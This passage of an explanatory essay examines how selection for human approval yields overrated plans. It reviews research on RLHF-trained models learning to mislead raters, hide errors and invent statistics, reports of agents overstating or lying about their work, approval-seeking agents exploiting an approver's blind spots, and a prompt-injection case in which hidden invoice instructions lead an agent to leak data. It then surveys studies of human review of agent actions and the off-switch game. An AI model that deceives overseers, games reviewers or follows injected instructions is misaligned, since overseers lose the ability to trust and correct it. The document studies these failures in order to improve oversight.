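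The town does best on average when the system considers nine plans. Up to that point, the wider choice of ordinary plans is worth the extra risk. Beyond it, the submitted plans get higher ratings but produce worse results, even though the system never tries to deceive anybody and the councillors' judgement hasn't declined.

### Worlds designed to seduce

Armstrong made a more dramatic version of this argument in 2014, two years after his essay on summaries. He imagined an evil superintelligence that can only design future worlds and show them to people, along with the steps that would bring each one about. If people approve a world, it comes to exist. The AI has to be honest about everything else, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds.

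The AI therefore designs what Armstrong called a siren world, one that seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering. The world might at first look complicated and a little frightening, but hint at something interesting. As viewers investigate, they feel that they are learning what they really value, and each doubt they raise ends up convincing them further that the AI understands them. The suffering is in a part of the world too complicated for them to reach, and it is easy to hide because a whole world contains far more than any inspection can cover.

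Armstrong then considered the same problem without the AI. A siren world is a possible world whether or not anybody designs it, so a search through all possible worlds for the one that people would approve most could find it.

Siren worlds may be rare, since they need both the suffering and the machinery to conceal it. Armstrong thought a search also risked finding a marketing world, which scores as high as possible on the viewers' criteria but contains no hidden evil. He imagined two superintelligences competing to produce the world that looks happiest. One looks after people who are happy and free, while the other runs lifelike puppets that it can make smile whenever anyone is looking. The puppet world will look happier, because truly happy people don't show their happiness all the time.

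A plan for the flood town that only looks good might put the biggest new pump beside the town hall, where the councillors will see it every day, and leave the culvert under the road unchanged. Extra checks don't necessarily help. If a plan has to pass checks based on a summary, a computer model and a site visit, the search will find one that passes all three, whether or not it would reduce flooding.

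### Whether a top score makes a plan worse

One commenter thought that Armstrong had proved less than he claimed. The world that scores highest on the criteria people actually use probably isn't the one they would want most if they knew everything, but the commenter asked why it should be *worse* than a random world that scores reasonably well on those criteria. If the criteria are people's best guide to what they would want if they knew everything, the top scorer is still their best bet.

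Armstrong granted that the top scorer isn't automatically worse, but argued that maximising B will probably use up resources that A needs. For example, if people really want apples but judge worlds by their bananas, the winning world will probably grow no apples. Another reader complained that this was a long-winded way of saying that you shouldn't maximise the wrong thing. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that nobody has the right thing to maximise.

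The commenter's argument holds if the errors in the councillors' ratings are random and bell-shaped, with the same spread for every plan. The top-rated plan is then the best bet however many plans there are, even though its rating is probably too high. The argument fails in the example above because the largest errors fall on the highest-rated plans. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) attributes the selection of poor answers from large sets to errors of this kind, in the tail of the distribution. *Whether or Where?* (2026) also concludes that whether a larger set can do harm depends on the tail. An approver's average accuracy is therefore the wrong thing to measure, because it mostly reflects plans that the search would never submit.

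Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality can change direction at most once as the number of candidates grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The commenter described the first pattern and Armstrong the second. The councillors can't tell from their own ratings which pattern applies, because the ratings go up in all four.

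*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robot arms. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a checker predicted what each would do, and the arm carried out the one with the best score for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to the checker, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres.

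| All 60 tasks | Finished safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, flawed checker | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, perfect checker | 49.8% | 4.5% |

The wider search still helped on average, but the checker's errors removed most of the gain in safety. On some tasks, searching more widely made safety worse. When the arm had to put a banana in its place, the share of runs that broke a safety rule rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. However, the researchers highlighted this task because it showed the effect strongly, and there were only ten runs at each setting.

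Khattar and colleagues also tried rejecting every candidate that the checker predicted would be unsafe. In one set of saved decisions, the number of unsafe choices that still got through rose from 95 when there were five candidates to 161 when there were 75. The councillors would have the same problem if they rejected every plan that worried them, because any dangerous plans left would be ones whose danger they hadn't noticed.

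### Approvers who see only part of the result

Even if a system doesn't compare thousands of plans before each vote, it can produce plans that people overrate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparison happens during training, which strengthens whatever behavior people rated highly. Those people may have seen only part of what the system did.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while its user sees only a log. The assistant can add a short instruction that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the assistant may not have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the errors. A user who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer the clean log to one that shows an error, and training on that preference teaches the assistant to hide errors.

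The mathematics is short. People rate what they believe happened, so training pushes up how good the system's behaviour looks. Lang and colleagues divide the difference between looks and reality into two kinds of error, which gives, on average,

how good it looks = how good it is + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose one behaviour looks best but a different one is best. According to the equation, this can happen only if people overestimate the first more than the second, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They call it *overjustification* when a system reduces underestimation in a way that makes the work itself worse.

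Overjustification gives people a more accurate picture, but it can take time or money away from the work itself. Suppose a PhD student meets their supervisor for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning the next steps. If they use the whole hour to show how hard they worked, the supervisor is better informed but the project suffers. Similarly, a system that ran the town's pumps might spend the maintenance money on daily reports to the council.

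A trusting user gets hidden errors, but being more suspicious doesn't solve the problem because it leads to padding. In a second example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the assistant asks for a detailed one, which the user would rather not read. A user who takes an empty log as a sign of laziness will end up training the assistant to produce the detailed log every time.

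One remedy is to give the training method an accurate model of what the person saw and concluded from it. In four small tests with a simulated person, this led to the best behaviour three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth test, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback could show how much the person minded the suppression. With real people, developers would also need to know what each person believed when they saw an empty log.

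### Models that learned to mislead raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an early test of whether this happens to real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small models with ordinary methods and did not instruct them to deceive. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

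| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs people approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on this kind of question | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were correct barely changed. The students rating the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they had not become lazy. The reading model had learned to invent convincing statistics and to stop contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the few tests a rater was likely to try.

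When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often, so the problem was what the training rewarded. The time limits probably made the raters easier to fool, and the study didn't test how well they would do with an afternoon. Councillors have a fortnight, but they have to check 600 steps in that time.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found similar effects. RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%, but it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

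*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a listener's mind. With a stubborn listener, the number of invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 rounds of training. The models also used false information more often when trained against a stubborn listener than against a neutral one. If developers train a model on the votes of a council that is hard to convince, the model may therefore learn to use more false information.

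Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that, in everyday use, current systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. The essay suggests that this is mainly due to the way developers grade such tasks in training, and calls the result "apparent success seeking". Nolan's *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Fortune, 2026) also reports that some agents appear to lie about their work.

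*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* accepts the description but argues that the behaviour is more like a reflex than a pursuit of reward, because it continues even when the user makes clear that they hate it. If so, the habit should be fairly easy to recognise, because it will look much the same each time. A system pursuing approval would instead adapt to whatever check the council introduced.

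### Agents that want a high mark

Turner and Baker (2022) argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that developers shouldn't build agents whose main aim is to find highly rated plans. They imagine a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would *judge* to be working hard.

At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. Then the second one notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, gives better marks to plans that involve the gym, so he starts spending his time there. Once he is much cleverer than she is, he looks for the argument or trick that would make her give the highest mark possible, and no longer considers schoolwork. The first boy never looks for such a trick because it wouldn't help him work hard.

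The second boy doesn't have to manipulate his mother in person. An agent that wanted plans Albert Einstein would have rated highly would have the same reason to look for Einstein's blind spots, even though Einstein is dead. An approval-directed agent that judges plans by Hugh's present standards would also have this reason to look for Hugh's blind spots.

Turner proposed giving up some designs, including approval-directed agents and some kinds of indirect normativity. The danger that an agent will fool its approver is smaller if it picks from a short list of simple actions. But if one action can be three paragraphs of English, Turner expected a clever agent to find three paragraphs that fool the approver.

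Some commenters worried that this ruled out planning, which useful systems can hardly do without. Turner replied that planning was fine, and that the trouble starts when a plan's rating itself becomes the goal. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't searching for mistakes in their own sense of fun.

The toughest critic asked what the alternative was. Someone who tries to teach a boy to value learning may get his values slightly wrong. He might come to value difficulty instead, and take increasingly hard courses while his marks fall. Similarly, an AI system that developers reward for making diamonds could learn to value clear, pretty stones, and make huge amounts of quartz instead.

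Turner thought that an agent could have imperfect values and still turn out well. People love their mothers without having exactly the right concept of love, and they don't look for ways to be mistaken about it. But an agent that wants high marks looks for the marker's mistakes, so one bad mistake among all the possible plans is enough to ruin the result. The critic replied that the marker only has to be good enough that the agent can't find its mistakes. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a marker that was secure against an agent as clever as the marker. Another commenter doubted that the two designs differ much from the designer's point of view, since the agent could find what it considers a brilliant new way to make diamonds and the designer could call it cheating.

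The critic is right that the first boy's values must come from somewhere, and people's judgements are the obvious source. But this supports using ratings to teach a system what to care about more than it supports having the finished system search for the plan people will rate highest. The system would be doing that search if it chose its drafts for the council by predicting the vote.

### Searching less and settling for good enough

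The simplest remedy is to consider fewer plans. In the example, the system should stop at nine, but nobody could work that out without knowing how common disasters are and how bad they would be. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding the best number, but it needs a set of answers whose scores and true quality are both known. Developers can get such a set for maths problems, but for thirty-year flood plans they would have to wait thirty years to learn the true quality.

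Armstrong preferred choosing at random among plans that are good enough. Suppose the system has a large pool of plans from the example and submits a random one from the top half, tenth or hundredth by rating.

| Choose at random from | Chance of a disaster | Average worth to the town |
|---|---|---|
| The top half | 0.2% | 73 |
| The top tenth | 1% | 84 |
| The top hundredth | 10% | −10 |

A random choice from the top tenth is worth slightly more on average than the best of nine, and the risk of disaster stays at 1% however large the pool is. The system can get the same odds by drafting plans one at a time and stopping at the first that would rank in the top tenth, which takes about ten drafts. Raising the standard to the top hundredth makes disaster much more likely, because it removes ordinary plans and keeps all the disastrous ones.

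The council would have to guess where to set the standard and explain to residents why it had passed over plans with better ratings. Another reader was horrified by the whole approach, which amounts to admitting that the criteria are wrong in some unknown way and then following them less effectively. Turner and Baker argue that if really good plans are rare, most of those that meet a high standard could still be dangerous.

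A compromise is to choose a plan at random but favour high scores, using the Boltzmann formula with a plan's score in place of its expected utility. The parameter β controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. Khattar and colleagues tried this with 75 candidates. When the checker wrongly predicted that the arm would respond weakly, the best value of β raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% compared with always taking the top scorer. When the checker misplaced objects, the best β raised it only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single value was best for every kind of error.

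*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that a simple variant of best-of-N eliminates the problem when success is measured by how often an answer wins a comparison. That measure is reasonable for a chatbot, but, as in the example of the drive across the bridge, it counts a disaster the same as any other loss.

Armstrong also suggested restricting what the search can consider. If people name 25 important yes-or-no decisions, there are 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible futures. He thought that was few enough to make a marketing world unlikely, provided that none of the decisions switches on an AI that is itself optimizing for a high score. The council could restrict the system to combinations of measures that other towns have tried. The system would then miss good new ideas, and the council may have wanted an AI system to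 find those.

All these remedies depend on drafts that haven't already been optimized to look good. If RLHF has taught the system to write plans that people overrate, every draft is a product of that training, and taking nine of them or choosing at random won't undo it.

### Asking how the system found the plan

Two towns could receive identical plans and have good reason to treat them differently. In the example, a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a disaster if it was the system's first draft, but it is almost certainly a disaster if the system chose it from 10,000 drafts because it had the highest predicted approval. The approver should therefore evaluate the process that produced the plan as well as the plan itself.

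Most of the questions are simple, such as how many drafts the system discarded, what score it used to choose between them, and whether people like the councillors supplied the ratings that trained it. Developers can record the answers, and the retired teacher can understand them without knowing anything about pumps. Lang and colleagues point out that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how a system behaves could give it correct feedback without seeing any results. No councillor will know that much, but knowing a little about the process helps for the same reason.

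The records would still leave out a good deal, because a neural network may compare many options internally before it writes anything, and the count of drafts won't include them. Christiano's internal approval-direction is meant to make that reasoning subject to approval too, and MONA limits the outcomes that training can teach a system to scheme for. Developers could also wait for the results before rewarding the system, but this helps only if the results arrive soon enough.

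The council can also ask for a review from someone whose judgment the system didn't use to choose the plan, such as an engineer from another county. If the system chose the plan by predicting the councillors' votes, it hasn't selected the plan to get past the engineer, so the engineer's opinion is worth more than another councillor's. This works best the first time. If the engineer catches nine disastrous plans in ten, and the system answers each refusal by submitting a different disastrous plan, one will get through after an average of ten attempts. The council should therefore count every resubmission as another draft, and find a new engineer after the first few.

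## How people review the plans and actions of AI agents

An outside engineer can help a council review a plan only by reading it. Researchers have recently started to measure how carefully approvers read. Most of these researchers study coding agents, because software developers already answer requests for approval all day.

A councillor who wrongly approves step 212 may not have read it. They may have read it closely, but on a page that left out how little water the channel beside the road can carry. Or the harm may have been impossible to predict from what the town knew. A rest might help with inattention, and a better page would supply the missing information, but neither helps with harm that nobody can predict. A count of wrong approvals is therefore hard to use without knowing their causes.

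### Saying yes without reading

Anthropic tested the attention of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They used a coding agent in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

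The danger was visible on the screen, so missing information probably explains few of these mistakes. Fatigue may explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but it doesn't explain most of the mistakes, because about five in six testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. Some may already have had a habit of clicking yes. Others may not have cared much because the project wasn't theirs. Developers protecting their own work might do better.

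Users' settings give some reason to doubt that they review agents' actions carefully. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. The company published these figures to explain why software would now handle most approvals, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly.

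People's own accounts of how they review requests are only slightly more favorable. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought checking everything defeats the purpose of a fast agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

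### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. They may read plans more carefully, but the difference in rejection rates doesn't show that they judge plans well. Most single actions are probably routine and safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so rejecting 3% of them could be about right. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have gone wrong, or how many of the accepted ones did.

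The practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed often let an agent make small changes without a plan, but asked for one when the task was large, unfamiliar or sensitive. People who ask for a plan for these reasons probably expect to change it, and may reject the draft simply to ask for another version.

The most important explanation is that people can reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted. Felder and colleagues found that practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood the request, and paid less attention to whether its proposal would work. Suppose the council asked for a buyout plan that keeps the primary school. A councillor who checks in this way will vote against a plan that would demolish the school, but will approve one that keeps it and would flood the next village.

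The 39% is therefore decent evidence that users have preferences about plans and are willing to act on those preferences, but much weaker evidence about whether they foresee what the plans will do. Six of the ten practitioners described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or moving straight past them. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then inspected the resulting code line by line.

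### Judging a request by its scope

Practitioners can decide on many requests by looking at what the agent asks to access, without predicting the consequences. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 81.3% of practitioners were more willing to approve a request when the agent's access had clear limits, and 67.3% were less willing when the request didn't fit the task. Most said they would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or full control of the computer (56.1%). These rules are easy to apply and resemble the councillor's view that the town should keep its options open.

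Of the 115 practitioners surveyed, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agent behaved, though nobody tested this. However, 62.6% doubted that agents always did what they claimed to be doing, so at least a third of the respondents held both views. In the interviews, where people had to describe their understanding, almost half of the 18 participants said they had only a partial understanding or none.

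Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people refuse actions that don't fit the task. The 113 participants, who worked outside the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Each action came with a plain description of what it would do, including any money or private data involved.

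One group had to approve every action. A second group used software that allowed eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten. A third group first set its own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Unrequested action | Approved, asked about everything | Approved, software filtered first | Approved, own rules |
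|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The last column exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out people whose rules had already blocked or allowed the action. But when Yan counted every unrequested action, including those already decided by a rule, the group with its own rules still let through about 60%. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act.

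These approvals aren't all mistakes. Confirming a flight is helpful, and someone might be glad of it without having requested it. It is more troubling that people approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should *never* take. The assistant asked them about such an action in 56 cases, and they said yes in 24. They could see what the action would do, so a badly written prompt or an unforeseeable consequence doesn't explain the change. They may have stopped paying attention, or changed their minds when the request came up in the middle of a trip.

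People reported feeling about equally in control under all three designs, although the designs didn't protect them equally well. The accounts and money were imaginary, which may have made people more relaxed. Yan added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among those recruited earlier.

### What an approval prompt leaves out

Careful reading doesn't help if the approval prompt omits what the person needs to know. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused damage. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent asked, but the prompt didn't show what would happen to the files. Some reports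 involved both.

An approval prompt might show the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine. Approving it runs whatever code that file contains, and a developer can't tell from the command whether somebody may have hidden something harmful there. We can't tell from public reports how often this happens, because people rarely report commands that worked.

Missing information can also lead to inattention, because people who learn that the prompts rarely tell them anything useful have a good reason to stop reading them. Zhong and colleagues argue that users allow everything because there are too many prompts and the prompts contain too little information.

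Rules based on scope can fail for the same reason. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98.1% of practitioners were more willing to approve an action that only reads files. But reading a file can expose secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and a user can't undo a leak the way they can restore a deleted file from a backup. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack that Zhong and colleagues analysed.

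### Showing the combined effect of several steps

An approval prompt can describe the next action completely without revealing the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the file name looks ordinary and the request fits the task. Sending the file breaks the user's instructions only because the agent put the raw invoices in it several steps earlier.

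Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
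| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, the added sentence said that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It didn't say whether that broke the rules, so the person still had to compare the action with the instructions at the top of the screen.

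Between the screen with the least information and the one with the most, approvals of harmful requests fell from 66 to 29 out of 120, while approvals of harmless ones fell from 110 to 103. This suggests people weren't just becoming more suspicious of everything. With more information, the volunteers also did better on questions about what was happening, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but they found the work more demanding.

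Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step only reorganised those facts, and its effect is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that this step reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The study had only 20 people per screen, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

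The added sentence didn't help with harm that depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the sentence and 7 of 30 with the log alone. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step account. This weakness matters for the flood plan because step 212 is dangerous only when combined with the empty low bank and the narrow channel.

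Even with the fullest screen, which showed the instructions, the history and the consequence, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. A lack of information therefore can't fully explain their mistakes. About half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use, and Anthropic's testers suggest that people's attention would fade there.

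The sentence also has to be right, as it always was in the experiment. When Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software meant to detect the consequences, it recognised 107 of 120 violations. If it misses one in real use, the person won't see a warning. Nobody has yet tested whether people would notice if a confidently worded sentence was wrong.

### Reviewing a plan part by part

Waypoint, the tool that Felder and colleagues built, applies a similar idea to whole plans. It separates a plan's assumptions from its decisions and from the tests that will show whether each phase worked. A label on each assumption shows whether the agent found evidence for it in the existing code, took it from a named outside source, intends to test it later or is only asserting it. The plan also lists what the agent couldn't inspect. Developers can comment on any part of the plan or reject a single assumption.

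In the flood plan, the claim that the channel can carry the pumped water might be labelled "asserted". A councillor could then have the channel measured without reading the other 599 steps.

Sixteen developers planned one new feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with an ordinary plan mode. They rated their control over the review at 4.13 out of 5 with Waypoint and 3.25 without it. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan they made with Waypoint, and 15 of the 16 said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do. But their scores on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan didn't differ significantly, though a quiz that short could easily have missed a modest improvement.

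Developers may have been more willing to proceed with Waypoint because they had improved the plan, which would make it less worrying that the tool didn't increase their understanding. They made 20 requests for tests or evidence with Waypoint, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and 15 corrections or additions to what the software should do, compared with 7. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer didn't ask for anything.

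Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans. With Waypoint, the agents followed 31 of the 33 changes that developers had requested and the accepted plans included, compared with 11 of 18 without it. One agent in the ordinary mode passed every test of the new feature but skipped the planned web and mobile parts, so the developer who approved its plan could have understood the plan perfectly and still been wrong about what the agent would do.

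### Making people question the plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted faults in an AI system's plans, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command. They asked 214 people to review the system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. One plan contained a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, one included irrelevant steps and two were sound.

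Before giving a final opinion, one group had to name an assumption that a step in the plan relied on. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. The exercises had no right answers, so they couldn't test people's understanding the way asking them to explain a mechanism can.

People who questioned assumptions were the least likely to accept faulty work, and people who asked "what if?" were the most likely. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one. Questioning assumptions didn't do significantly better than no exercise, although Ghosh and colleagues recommend it as the most effective option.

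The researchers' regression, which allows for differences between people and tasks, reverses this result, putting accuracy at 33% for those who questioned assumptions and 58% for those who asked "what if?". It also makes people look more accurate on the faulty plans, although the raw figures show they were less accurate. Swapped labels for right and wrong answers in the regression may explain both reversals. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment only weakly supports either exercise.

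People rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but doing both didn't make them significantly better at catching faults. An approval procedure may therefore not improve the council's decisions, even if the council enjoys it and finds it thorough.

Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 people think aloud as they worked through the exercises. The "what if?" question should have made them trace a change through the rest of the plan, but they often rechecked whether the plan sounded logical instead. The councillors would need to trace effects in this way for step 212. Doing so should have been easier in the experiment, where each plan had only a few steps and participants could read the finished draft.

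### Consequences that no screen could show

In all these experiments, the researchers knew in advance which requests or plans they counted as bad. They had written the dangerous command, put the raw invoices in the file and taken the necessary step out of the plan. The experiments can therefore measure whether people notice a problem, and whether they do so more often when the screen shows more. Researchers probably could not plant a consequence that nobody can infer. The improvement from 55.0% to 24.2% gives no reason to expect a similar improvement for harms that neither the approver nor the software has identified.

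One practitioner told Felder and colleagues that certain project constraints existed only "in someone's head", where no agent or document search would find them. The right colleague could have supplied that missing information. But if the effect of the pump rules depends on how people will use land that is still full of houses, no colleague knows what that effect will be.

Zhong and colleagues let the agent act before the user decides. Their system keeps all the agent's file changes separate from the originals. The user then sees which files the agent changed, moved or deleted, and chooses whether to keep the result. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked right to the agent, but they were still waiting for the user's decision. Users don't have to predict a side effect that already appears in the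 list of changes, but they do have to recognise that it is harmful.

Working in a separate copy first doesn't help when the agent reads a password, so the system asks before the agent opens sensitive files. Most of the flood plan can't be carried out in a copy of the town first either, but the council could test the new insurance terms on records of past floods before signing anything.

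## Working out what an approval is worth and when to ask for it

The council will eventually vote, and someone will then have to decide how much weight to give its approval. An approval is evidence about a plan, much as a test result is evidence about a patient. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the approver says yes to harmful plans and how often they say yes to harmless ones.

### How much a yes lowers the risk

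Suppose that 10% of a system's proposals are harmful. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of harmful requests and 91.7% of harmless ones. If an approver with those rates says yes, the chance that the proposal is harmful is

(0.1 × 0.550) / (0.1 × 0.550 + 0.9 × 0.917) = 6.2%

People with the most informative screen approved 24.2% of harmful requests and 85.8% of harmless ones. When one of them approves a request, the risk that it is harmful falls to 3.0%.

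A quicker way to do the sum is to divide the approval rate for harmless proposals by the rate for harmful ones, then multiply the original odds by that ratio. The ratio is about 1.7 for the first approver and 3.5 for the second, so their approval raises the odds that a proposal is harmless from 9 to 1 to 15 to 1 and 32 to 1, respectively. Someone who approves everything has a ratio of 1, so their approval doesn't change the odds.

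The answer also depends on how common harmful proposals are. If half of all proposals are harmful, as in the experiment, a proposal the first approver accepts still has a 37.5% chance of being harmful, and one the second accepts has a 22.0% chance. If 10% are harmful, only about 37% of the proposals each approver refuses are harmful, so most refusals block harmless ones.

The ratio can also be below 1. In the earlier example of a system that picked from 10,000 drafts, the councillors rated disasters above every ordinary plan. If an approver passes 95% of harmful plans and 85% of harmless ones, a plan with a 10% chance of being harmful has an 11% chance once it is approved. Approval rates therefore apply only to plans that come from the same sort of process as the plans used to measure those rates.

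Adding approvers helps if they make different mistakes. If two people with the first set of rates judge independently and both approve, the risk falls to 3.8%. But if they read the same summary and it leaves out the next village, the second approval may not lower the risk any further.

### When asking pays

Asking for approval isn't always worthwhile, even when it lowers the risk, because approvers also turn down good plans. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an AI system that wants to help a person should let that person stop it. The system can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth nothing to anybody. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the system off.

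The system is trying to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly how much the action is worth to them. The person does know. The benefit of asking, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the action's worth to the person, π(U) is the probability that they allow an action of that worth, and E is the average over the possible values of U, weighted by the probability the system assigns to each.

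If a plan has a 0.9 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.1 probability of being worth −50, carrying it out without asking for approval is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average.

| Who decides | Good plans approved | Harmful plans approved | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system, without asking | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| A perfect approver | 100% | 0% | 9 |
| The approver with the most informative screen | 85.8% | 24.2% | 6.5 |
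| The approver with a short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 5.5 |
| Someone who approves everything | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Someone who tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a system never does worse by asking a perfect approver than by acting without asking or switching itself off. It does strictly better whenever it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being harmful, because the approver allows the action only if it is good. A system that chose its actions on this basis would have no reason to disable its off switch.

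Asking an approver who makes mistakes can be worse than not asking. If the chance of harm in the example falls to 1%, acting unasked is worth 9.4, asking the approver with the short description is worth 8.8, and asking the one with the better screen is worth 8.4. The more careful approver does worse because they refuse more good plans and there is very little harm to catch. With these payoffs, asking either of them is better than acting unasked only if the chance of harm is above about 3.6%. This is a respectable argument for letting software handle routine actions, but it fails if the rare harm is severe enough. If the harm is valued at −500 instead of −50, acting unasked is worth 4.9, while asking is worth 6.3 with the short description and 7.3 with the better screen.

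Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the limits of asking with a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the car to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler couldn't tell good driving from bad. For a system whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the benefit of asking comes to

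Δ = σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled)

The slope measures how fast the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. The second term is what the system would lose if the person's interventions were random. Asking is therefore most useful when the system is very unsure and the person's answers reflect the action's worth. If approval doesn't become more likely as actions improve, the first term is zero or negative and asking can't help.

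Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes with a version of the Boltzmann model, in which people approve a harmful action less than half the time, and approve it less often the more harmful it is. The volunteers who saw a short description approved 55.0% of harmful requests, so the model doesn't describe them.

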